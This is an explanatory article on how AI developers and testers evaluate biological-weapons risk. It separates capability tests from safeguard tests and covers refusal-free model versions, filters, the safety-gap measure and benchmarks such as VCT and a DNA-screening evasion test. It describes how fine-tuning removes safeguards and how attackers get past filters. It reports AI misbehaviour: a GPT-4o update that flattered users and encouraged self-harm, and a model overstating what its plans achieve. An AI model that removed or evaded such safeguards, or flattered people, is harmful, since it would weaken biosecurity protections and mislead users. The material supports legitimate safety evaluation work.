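# How to evaluate the biological risk of AI models: measuring capability and measuring the robustness of safeguards

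## What is a biorisk evaluation, and what are safeguards?

A biorisk evaluation tests how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone do harm with biology. Testers are mostly concerned with biological weapons, which are disease-causing microbes or poisons produced by living things, released on purpose to sicken or kill people, animals or plants. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and some also give government bodies and outside specialists early access to a model. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others measure how hard it is to get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep a model from giving such help, from trained refusals to identity checks.

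### What developers and governments fear

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, skill, materials and equipment. Much of the knowledge is public but scattered through the scientific literature, and some of what working biologists know is never written down. A chat assistant can gather the published knowledge, explain it at the user's level and help when a procedure fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds that models can now supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn only in the laboratory. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

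Experts disagree about who gains most from this. A novice might attempt something that used to take years of training. A trained biologist needs less teaching but could work faster, or solve a problem that would otherwise have ended the project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both concerns among its aims, which include stopping models from meaningfully advancing weapons development, up to threats on the scale of a pandemic, and keeping such abilities out of novices' hands. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), an Axios news report, describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts. About 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon, or will within two to three years, and they saw less-skilled actors and states as the main threat.

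The size of the effect is still uncertain. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each put extra safeguards on new models because none of them could rule out that the models would help a novice. By August 2026 Anthropic had a firmer view. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company's own assessments show that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities that the person could not find anywhere else. (Researchers also use "uplift" more loosely, for any improvement over what people manage with an ordinary internet search.) Sceptics answer that knowledge is not the only obstacle, because an attacker still has to buy equipment, get regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and a model does none of that for them.

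Some evidence also comes from real use. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers with links to states of concern routinely get around its access controls, not as a sign of an imminent attack.

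Harmful biology often looks like useful biology, so a developer who blocked everything that might be dangerous would also block a good deal of medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the microbe they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on the toxic parts of a snake's venom. Anthropic gives both as examples of why a request alone seldom reveals the intention behind it.

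Developers test models before release because they need to know how dangerous a model could be before they can decide how much inconvenience its safeguards are worth. For some models, they can make that decision only once. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as carrying systemic risk to assess and reduce biological risks. However, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research institute GovAI, notes that the rules leave providers wide discretion over how they test and what they report. In the United States, according to Bettelheim and Owens, consultation between AI companies and federal officials was still voluntary in September 2026.

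### How a model learns

A language model is a program built around a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Most of these are also called weights, hence the term "open-weight". When someone types a question, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the parameters in a fixed series of calculations to give every possible next token a probability. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to build the answer one token at a time. Whatever the model has learned about biology is stored in the parameters, not in a separate file of facts from which a developer could delete entries.

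Training sets the model's parameters through many small corrections, so no engineer has to choose them by hand. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which developers train the model on a very large and varied body of text. It can take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, from trillions of tokens,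 and that developers then find it difficult to remove specific pieces of it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. It works the same way as the original training but on a far smaller scale, and researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Developers use it to turn a raw pretrained model, which only continues the text it receives, into an assistant that answers some questions and refuses others. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also train it to stop refusing, or train it on hazardous material that was not in its earlier training data. Adversarial fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to undo safeguards or add a harmful ability, and it costs a tiny fraction of what the model itself cost.

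### Where safeguards sit

Developers can put a safeguard in four places, and the place largely decides who is able to take it away.

The earliest place to add a safeguard is the training data. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents before pretraining so that the model never learns what is in them. This is difficult because the collections are huge and in many languages, automatic sorting makes mistakes, and whether a document is harmful can depend on who reads it. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may discover that a filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and then has to start again. A filter that removes too much throws out harmless science, which makes the model worse at that science.

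Other safeguards are built into the model's parameters. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples and human ratings that reward it for declining dangerous requests. Developers strengthen this with adversarial training, in which they devise attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to handle them properly. Both methods change how the model responds to requests but aren't meant to change what it knows. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge of a hazardous subject from a finished model, though it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it.

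A third group of safeguards is outside the model. People usually use a model as part of a system, which combines one or more models with other software on the developer's servers. ChatGPT, for example, is the system around the model GPT-5. The other software can include filters that scan what users type and what the model produces. Anthropic's filters are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that check for hazardous biology. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model in biology. At launch, Anthropic set these filters so broadly that they caught almost all biology questions, including plainly innocent ones, and it said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August 2026 cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests, which mostly helped students and people with everyday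 health questions. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Developers can also look for patterns of misuse across many conversations and close the accounts responsible.

Finally, there are rules about who gets access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two products built on the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. The risk therefore depends on more than the model's parameters. Testing Fable 5.2 reveals little about what an approved laboratory, or someone posing as one, could do with Mythos 5.2. GovAI finds that evaluators have examined such trusted-access arrangements less consistently than ordinary public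 use.

Developers stack these layers so that one can catch what another misses. Testing them separately can reveal a weakness in one layer that the others conceal. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found such a weakness in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its release on 17 November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With every safeguard running, the system refused all the requests in one set of hazardous tasks. With the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of them, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every one in the same condition. Ordinary users would not have noticed the difference, because the filters blocked these requests. But attackers sometimes get past filters, and developers switch them off for trusted customers, which leaves only the model's own refusals. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI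 supplied a new version that refused every request with the filters off.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Developers can use all four layers only with a hosted model, one that people reach through the developer's servers. The parameters stay on those servers, and all requests and answers pass through the filters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. Some companies take a middle course, keeping the parameters but letting customers fine-tune the model through a controlled interface, which allows the same kind of tampering to a more limited extent.

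People who run the model on their own computers can avoid the outer layers of safeguards. A developer may publish a filter with the parameters, but users don't have to turn it on. The developer can't see conversations, so it can't spot suspicious patterns or close accounts, and rules about access have little effect when anyone can copy the file. The remaining safeguards are the choice of training data and whatever the developer built into the parameters. But users can change the parameters directly, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so they see the practical goal as making harmful fine-tuning burdensome. Researchers measure how burdensome it is when they study tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard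 to survive changes to the model.

An open-weight release also cannot be undone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it had begun to flatter users excessively and to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released later that year and that people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Websites that host model weights can remove a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep and share their copies.

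Because a developer can do so little after releasing an open-weight model, OpenAI's researchers, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gave more weight than for earlier models to the harm gpt-oss would add beyond what existing models already made possible. This comparison is reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can add up to a large increase that no one assessed as a whole.

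There is still a strong case for open weights. Universities and small firms that cannot afford to train a leading model can study and adapt one, hospitals and others with private data can run one on their own machines, and much independent safety research depends on access to the parameters. A hosted model's parameters could also be stolen. The thief would then have the same freedom as an open-weight user, and hosted models are on average more capable than open-weight ones.

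### Language models and genome models

Biosecurity specialists worry about both language models and genome models. A language model takes in and produces text, so the danger lies in its explanations and advice. A genome model takes in genetic sequences. Cells store hereditary instructions in DNA, a long chain of four chemical units written as the letters A, C, G and T. A genome model trains on vast collections of these sequences by predicting missing or following letters, much as a language model trains on prose. Its tokens are single letters or short runs of them.

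A model trained on biological data can score how plausible a sequence is compared with those found in nature, and biologists can use a change in that score to guess whether a mutation will do damage. Some of these models can also write new sequences from a starting point. Researchers have used one to design the whole genome of a working virus, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore tests these models on how well they predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes), rather than with questions in plain English.

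The two kinds of model therefore raise different concerns. A genome model produces a string of letters, which is of little use to someone who can't judge it, have it made and test it in a laboratory, so the model on its own is more useful to an expert than to a novice. This distinction has started to weaken, because language models can now operate specialised biological tools for a user, and developers are adding chat interfaces to the tools themselves. It is still unclear how much this helps people without training.

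Safeguards differ as well. A model that reads only biological sequences receives no written requests it could refuse, and most biological AI tools are open-weight, so server-side filters are seldom an option. Developers who add safeguards have mainly left hazardous sequences out of the training data, but there is serious doubt that this holds up against someone who later fine-tunes the model. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguard.

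## What is the difference between testing capability and testing safeguards?

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a subject when it is fully using its abilities and no safeguards restrict it. A safeguard evaluation measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. People confuse the two partly because testers can use the same list of dangerous questions for both. But a score that provides good evidence about the safeguards may provide none about capability.

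### What a low score can mean

A model may do badly on a test of dangerous biology because it lacks the knowledge to answer, because it refuses to give answers it could produce, or because a filter outside the model stops the exchange before any answer reaches the tester. Only the first explanation should reassure a developer who is about to publish the model's parameters, because people who download the model can remove the refusals and the filters.

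OpenAI met this problem with gpt-oss in August 2025. One of its biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to comply. The researchers made a refusal-free copy of the model, which developers often call "helpful-only". In a separate run, they took a near-final copy of gpt-oss that still mostly refused this test and trained it both to comply and to get better at biology. That copy scored higher than human experts. Its score rose partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it gained new ability, so the released model did not already have all the knowledge behind the increase.

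The zero was also limited to the Gryphon test. OpenAI's other biology tests mostly ask harmless questions about laboratory work. The released model seldom refused these, and it did well on one of the tests, which covers biologists' unwritten know-how. The Gryphon result alone would have given a very wrong idea of what the model knew.

Blocking confuses scores in a different way, because when Claude Fable's filters stop a request, it goes to a weaker Claude model, whose work then counts towards the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests done before release, gives examples from two tests unrelated to weapons. In 324 attempts at multi-step tasks in ordinary software, the weaker model completed all or part of 11, and the filters ended four more, which Anthropic counted as failures. In a long programming test, the weaker model took over at least once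 in 72% of the runs, but for under 1% of the steps.

A low average trigger rate can hide a much higher rate in biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards on the original Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions. But those safeguards were then diverting almost every biology question to a weaker model, so a biology score from that system would have mostly measured the weaker model.

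### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 200 questions on hazardous biology, a model knows enough to answer 140, but it refuses 190 and gets seven of the other ten right. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, the model scores 7 out of 200, or 3.5%, while a version of the same model that never refuses scores 140 out of 200, or 70%.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different situations. The 3.5% applies to ordinary use, where someone who typed in these questions as written and gave up when the model refused would get very few right answers. The 70% applies to the worst case, where someone has stolen or downloaded the parameters and trained the refusals away. The 3.5% therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, nor does the 70% prove that any member of the public can get at it.

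Neither figure shows how hard it is to get from one to the other. To measure that, testers have to attack the model and record how much effort it took. The safeguards are weak if a small team gets 130 right answers from the model in an afternoon, but if a skilled team gets only 12 in a month, they are strong, at least against teams of that kind.

The tester should also report refusals separately, because a model that answered all 200 questions and got seven right would score 3.5% too. With some question formats, the score alone can reveal refusals. If these were multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing would get about 50 right, so ignorance could not explain a score of seven. Gryphon Free Response uses written answers, which are much harder to guess, so a low score could come from either ignorance or refusals.

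The refusal-free version is still needed because a model's accuracy on the ten questions it did answer is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other 190. Ten questions are a small sample, and a real model probably answers the ones that look most innocent. Here, seven out of ten matches the refusal-free version's 70% only because the numbers are invented.

### How each test goes wrong

A capability evaluation has to rule out refusals and blocking as causes of a low score, but it can still underestimate a model if the testers give it poor instructions, no search tool, or only one attempt at each problem. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and testers can't be sure they have fully done it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends treating a capability result as a lower bound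 and leaving a margin for what the testers missed.

Removing a model's refusals is itself difficult. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage, so there may be no earlier copy without refusals, and they have to make one specially. Anthropic took several of its weapons-related scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version meant to be refusal-free, because refusals lowered the other versions' scores. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions. Expert testers also found the model guessing at figures and overstating what its plans could achieve. Anthropic suspects that these faults may be worse in the refusal-free version, which would make it slightly worse than the model whose full ability it is meant to show.

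The labels developers give their tests and models are not much help either. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing requests. At that time, Anthropic tested models it called "low-refusal" without specifying how low their refusal rate was.

A safeguard evaluation fails when testers attack too weakly. People keep inventing new ways around safeguards, so testers cannot try them all, and the harmful output they extract is again only a lower bound on what an attacker could get. The weakest attack is to ask the model dangerous questions in plain words. Counting the refusals then shows how the model responds to someone who makes no effort to get around its safeguards.

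A safeguard evaluation also assumes that the model has a capability worth guarding. If the model can't answer the questions correctly, an attacker can bypass every safeguard and still get only wrong answers. A tester who judges the attack by the number of correct answers may then wrongly conclude that the safeguards worked. Bowen and colleagues would test the safeguards of a harmless model anyway, to practice for the next, more capable one. This is sensible as long as the testers count how often the model complies, whether or not its answers are correct.

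Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is, whether the test measures capability or safeguards. A developer in a hurry therefore benefits from testing badly, and a clean result from a weak test looks the same as one from a thorough test. Tests can also overstate risk, for example when easy textbook questions make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real work. That error comes from a badly chosen test, so more elicitation or stronger attacks would not fix it.

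Safeguard results can also go out of date sooner than capability results. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of diverted biology requests in August 2026 by rewriting its filters' rules, which took several weeks. After that change, a safeguard evaluation from July no longer described the product people were using, though a capability evaluation of the underlying model was as valid as before.

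### The four combinations

Bowen and colleagues set out what the two results imply together.

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Probably safe to release, hosted or with open weights | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| High capability | May be safe as a hosted model with restrictions; the parameters must stay private | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

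The table's "strong safeguards" work only while the developer controls the model, so the verdicts for open-weight models depend almost entirely on capability. For a capable hosted model with strong safeguards, the developer also has to protect the parameters from theft and be very careful about letting customers fine-tune the model.

A model's place in the table depends on the threshold chosen for "high". Bowen and colleagues classified four models from 2024, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate capability and 39 openly dangerous requests to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the others with 10–15%. If the threshold for high capability is 60%, GPT-4o should not have been released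 without stronger safeguards, o1 was fit only for hosted use, and the other two might have been safe even with open weights. If the threshold is 80%, all four models count as low in capability, and GPT-4o's compliance becomes a problem for the future.

The paper presents these figures as an illustration, and they don't support a stronger claim. The capability scores are lower bounds because only the released models were tested, not versions with refusals removed. The dangerous questions were also asked plainly, with no attempt to get around the refusals. A model that refuses 85–90% of plain requests might still comply when someone tries a little harder, so it would be rash to publish a model's parameters on this evidence.

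A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, can rest either on the model's inability to do harm or on safeguards that reliably prevent it. Some people therefore object that a developer doesn't need to test both. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also guide what the developer does next. They would use capability results to plan for the safeguards failing, and refusal results to judge whether the safeguards will be good enough for later models. For a single release the objection is partly right, because a model doesn't need safeguards if testers have really established that it can't help someone do harm. But developers of the most capable models can no longer make that argument, so they now depend on the safeguards.

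### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same model and differ only in their safeguards, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card. One capability evaluation can therefore cover both products, but each needs its own safeguard evaluation.

Anthropic labelled each test of the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with the version it used. It used Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable to see what ordinary users would get. The two versions have identical parameters, but on a test of technical command-line work that included some computational biology, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Chance could explain some of the difference, and Fable's filters may explain the rest, but Anthropic does not give a cause.

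Mythos still refuses some requests, so Anthropic needed a separate, refusal-free copy for its weapons tests. The same basic model can therefore produce three different biology scores, and readers need to know which version produced a given score.

The pair falls in the category of high capability and strong safeguards. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as over the lower threshold, partly out of caution, and judges that it falls short of the higher one. Mowshowitz agrees that version 5.2 has not reached the higher threshold, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have counted as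 reaching it.

Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. The company still released it, relying on filters, control over who gets exemptions from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's parameters. For the later Mythos 5.1, it called the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. That judgement can't rest on a lack of capability, so its reliability depends on how well the safeguards were tested.

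### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combines capability and compliance in a single measure. It defines a model's effective dangerous capabilities as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in these capabilities between the released model and the same model with its safeguards removed.

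The direct way to measure the gap would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be dangerous. Instead, they multiply the share of dangerous questions that the model agrees to answer by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related science. In the invented example, the released model answers 5% of the dangerous questions and gets 70% of the harmless ones right, which gives 3.5%. The refusal-free version answers all of the dangerous questions and has the same accuracy on the harmless ones, which gives 70%. The safety gap is the difference between the two results, 66.5 percentage points.

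To keep refusals out of the accuracy figure, the toolkit compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the start of its reply to each multiple-choice question. It records the most likely letter as the answer, even if the model would have written a refusal.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. As released, the models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. With the safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%, and their accuracy hardly changed. Meta's safeguards had made the models refuse dangerous requests without removing their knowledge.

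The gap also grew with model size. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. If every model complied with 95% of requests after its safeguards were removed, the combined figure would rise from about 52% to about 81%. For most of the released models, the combined figure stayed under 5% at every size. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no sign that the larger models carried more risk.

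The measure is rough. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering, and they warn that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used as proxies. Guessing alone gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so even a model with no relevant knowledge seems to have some dangerous capability once it stops refusing. Removing the safeguards can also damage the model. Fine-tuning typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though another removal method did not, and the multiple-choice scores did not reveal this damage.

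The name is a little misleading too, because a small gap does not mean a model is safe. The gap is zero for a capable model with no safeguards, since there is nothing to remove, and also for a model with no relevant knowledge. The gap also leaves out how much effort the attack took. Fine-tuning on 51 examples was enough to remove the Llama models' safeguards, but the gap would be the same if that had taken experts months.

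## How is a model's biological capability measured?

Developers can run a multiple-choice test in minutes and score it automatically. A trial of whether a model helps people do better laboratory work takes months and requires access to a laboratory. Developers therefore test every new model with question sets, while large trials with people are rare, even though the trials measure much more directly what developers and governments want to know.

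### Multiple-choice questions

WMDP-Bio is the best known of the inexpensive tests. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which a group of academics and companies published in 2024, and it has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. The specialists who wrote the questions chose subjects close to weapons work, or subjects that someone would have to learn first, and left out anything that would be dangerous to publish. It is therefore a proxy benchmark, a set of harmless questions whose scores testers take as a sign of hazardous ability. It suits research because a team can run it on dozens of versions of a model, for example before and after unlearning.

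Blind guessing would score 25%, which is the natural baseline. If a model scores near that and the testers have confirmed that it isn't refusing to answer, it probably lacks the background knowledge for anything harder. A high score is much weaker evidence, because people can find the same knowledge in textbooks. The test also barely distinguishes the leading models now. The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, already answered most such questions correctly, and guessing tricks and leaked questions can raise scores further.

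### Troubleshooting and laboratory protocols

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder because its questions are about practical problems that virologists run into in the lab. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and about one in 1,000 with ten.

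Models' scores on the test are compared with those of human experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts answered about 22% of questions correctly when they had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. SecureBio measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts. The model's lead is very large, but the experts were working alone and under a time limit. A virologist with a difficult problem would normally take longer and ask someone for help.

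ProtocolQA tests whether a model can correct a mistake that the question-writers put into a published laboratory procedure. OpenAI uses a version with written answers instead of multiple choice. Its expert baseline for this version is 54%, and some of its models still scored below that in early 2026. OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench from unpublished procedures that scientists wrote from their own experience. The threshold for this test is about 36%, the 80th-percentile score in a small group of experts. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists both tests for a life-sciences model, so the company was still using them in October 2026.

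A model that beats the experts on these tests can give specialist advice on a problem, at least when a specialist has written it down. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that fails questions that defeat most virologists might still be a great help to a beginner, who needs much simpler advice. Hard tests are therefore good for showing that a model has an unusual ability but poor for showing that it is harmless, and the reverse is true of easy tests.

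### Tasks for agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reacting to what happens. In an agent test, testers give the model a goal and access to a computer instead of a question.

In ReproBAIT, one of these tests, the agent has to rebuild a specialised biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. The original tool's published performance is the baseline, so a score of 100% means that the copy works as well as the original. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, averaged 82% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The refusal-free version of GPT-6.2 Astra later scored between 78% and 107%, depending on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the test with SecureBio, is interested in the result because some developers withhold parts of their tools to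 prevent misuse. Withholding parts protects less if an agent can reconstruct them, as AISI explains in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Another SecureBio test, which is closer to an actual crime, measures how often an agent can defeat commercial screening software. The refusal-free GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The refusal-free GPT-5.6 Sol had also done well, but by a method that SecureBio describes as already known and inconvenient in practice. A high score on such a test shows that the model can do one hazardous task on a computer, but a person would still have to do everything else.

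Some newer agent tests cover everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. Most earlier tests used charts and pictures that scientists had selected for publication, which are much tidier than the data instruments normally produce.

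### New tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) sorts its biology tests by the danger level they are meant to detect. A model reaches the High level if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It reaches the Critical level, roughly, if it could help an expert to create a new kind of threat or carry out the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since 2025, so another test of whether a model can troubleshoot like a virologist would make little difference. Most of the new tests measure scientific judgement, invention and independent laboratory work.

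Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out four evaluations that he had not seen before. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model could not have read the answers. With so few results, the score is imprecise. If each result counts once, a model that predicted 15 of the 21 correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 86%.

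EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein will be. OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately, because a model could make accurate predictions by copying a standard method, or invent an original method that doesn't work. The company tests creativity because, in its view, creativity could open routes to harm that nobody has thought to test for.

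The research group Sequitur Research designed a third test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of work in an advanced, well-equipped simulated laboratory. The model planned experiments on three harmless organisms, operated the instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no human guidance once it had started. OpenAI says it has not yet worked out what result would be worrying.

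Finally, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests would come up with new or secret ideas for biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They found the model weak at this and poor at combining known concepts into anything new. Two people's judgement is weak evidence, and because they kept their prompts simple, the result doesn't show what an expert could get from the model with detailed ones. OpenAI withheld the details because they might be dangerous, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

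### Getting the model's best performance

All these scores depend on how well testers elicit the model's capability. Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and they need to give it the right tools and enough attempts, and let it reason for long enough.

OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including a refusal-free one that both organisations call "railfree". SecureBio left refused questions out of its knowledge scores, which can mislead if a model refuses mainly the hardest questions. But the four versions that SecureBio plotted on the VCT all scored between about 59% and 62%, which suggests that refusals did not distort that result much. The version mattered much more on the screening test, where the launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task outright and the refusal-free version set a record.

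A model that can search, run code and check its own work can do things that it could not do from memory. Testers call the software that connects a model to its tools a harness, and SecureBio separately reports GPT-5.6 Sol's score without OpenAI's Codex harness (about 54% on the VCT). Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and they do worse if the tester cuts this short. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tools, harness, refusal-free versions and extended reasoning among the details that Anthropic disclosed about its tests. Without such details, readers cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model or the test set-up.

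The right number of attempts depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. SecureBio runs its knowledge tests at least ten times and averages the results, which gives a reliable estimate of how the model does on a single try. An attacker, however, could try repeatedly. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The 89% figure is relevant if the attacker can recognise the good answer, for instance by checking it with a computer program. If the only way to check an answer is a month of laboratory work, 20% is more realistic.

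Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. A determined attacker could work on the model for as long as it was available.

### Do people do better with a model?

Unlike the tests described so far, a human uplift trial includes the people the model is supposed to help. Researchers give one group a model and internet access, give another only internet access, and compare how well the two groups do.

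Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, ran a trial of this kind on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical training and could program, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

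The abstract gives the result as "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of just under 18%. Accuracy with models was therefore about three and a half times as high, which is a large increase, but the assisted novices still got most questions wrong.

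With a language model, the novices' score on the VCT rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the expert baseline. They also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with an expert baseline. However, the experts had at most half an hour per question and no language model, so these results don't show that novices match experts who use the same tools. The results for the written questions also depend on just ten people.

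The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. The novices evidently overruled good answers or asked for the wrong things. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, probably because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so people without models didn't have to find it.

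Someone can know what to do in a laboratory and still do it badly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether models help novices do such work. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, published a co-author's reflections on the trial. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. They worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The group with models could use the leading ones of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

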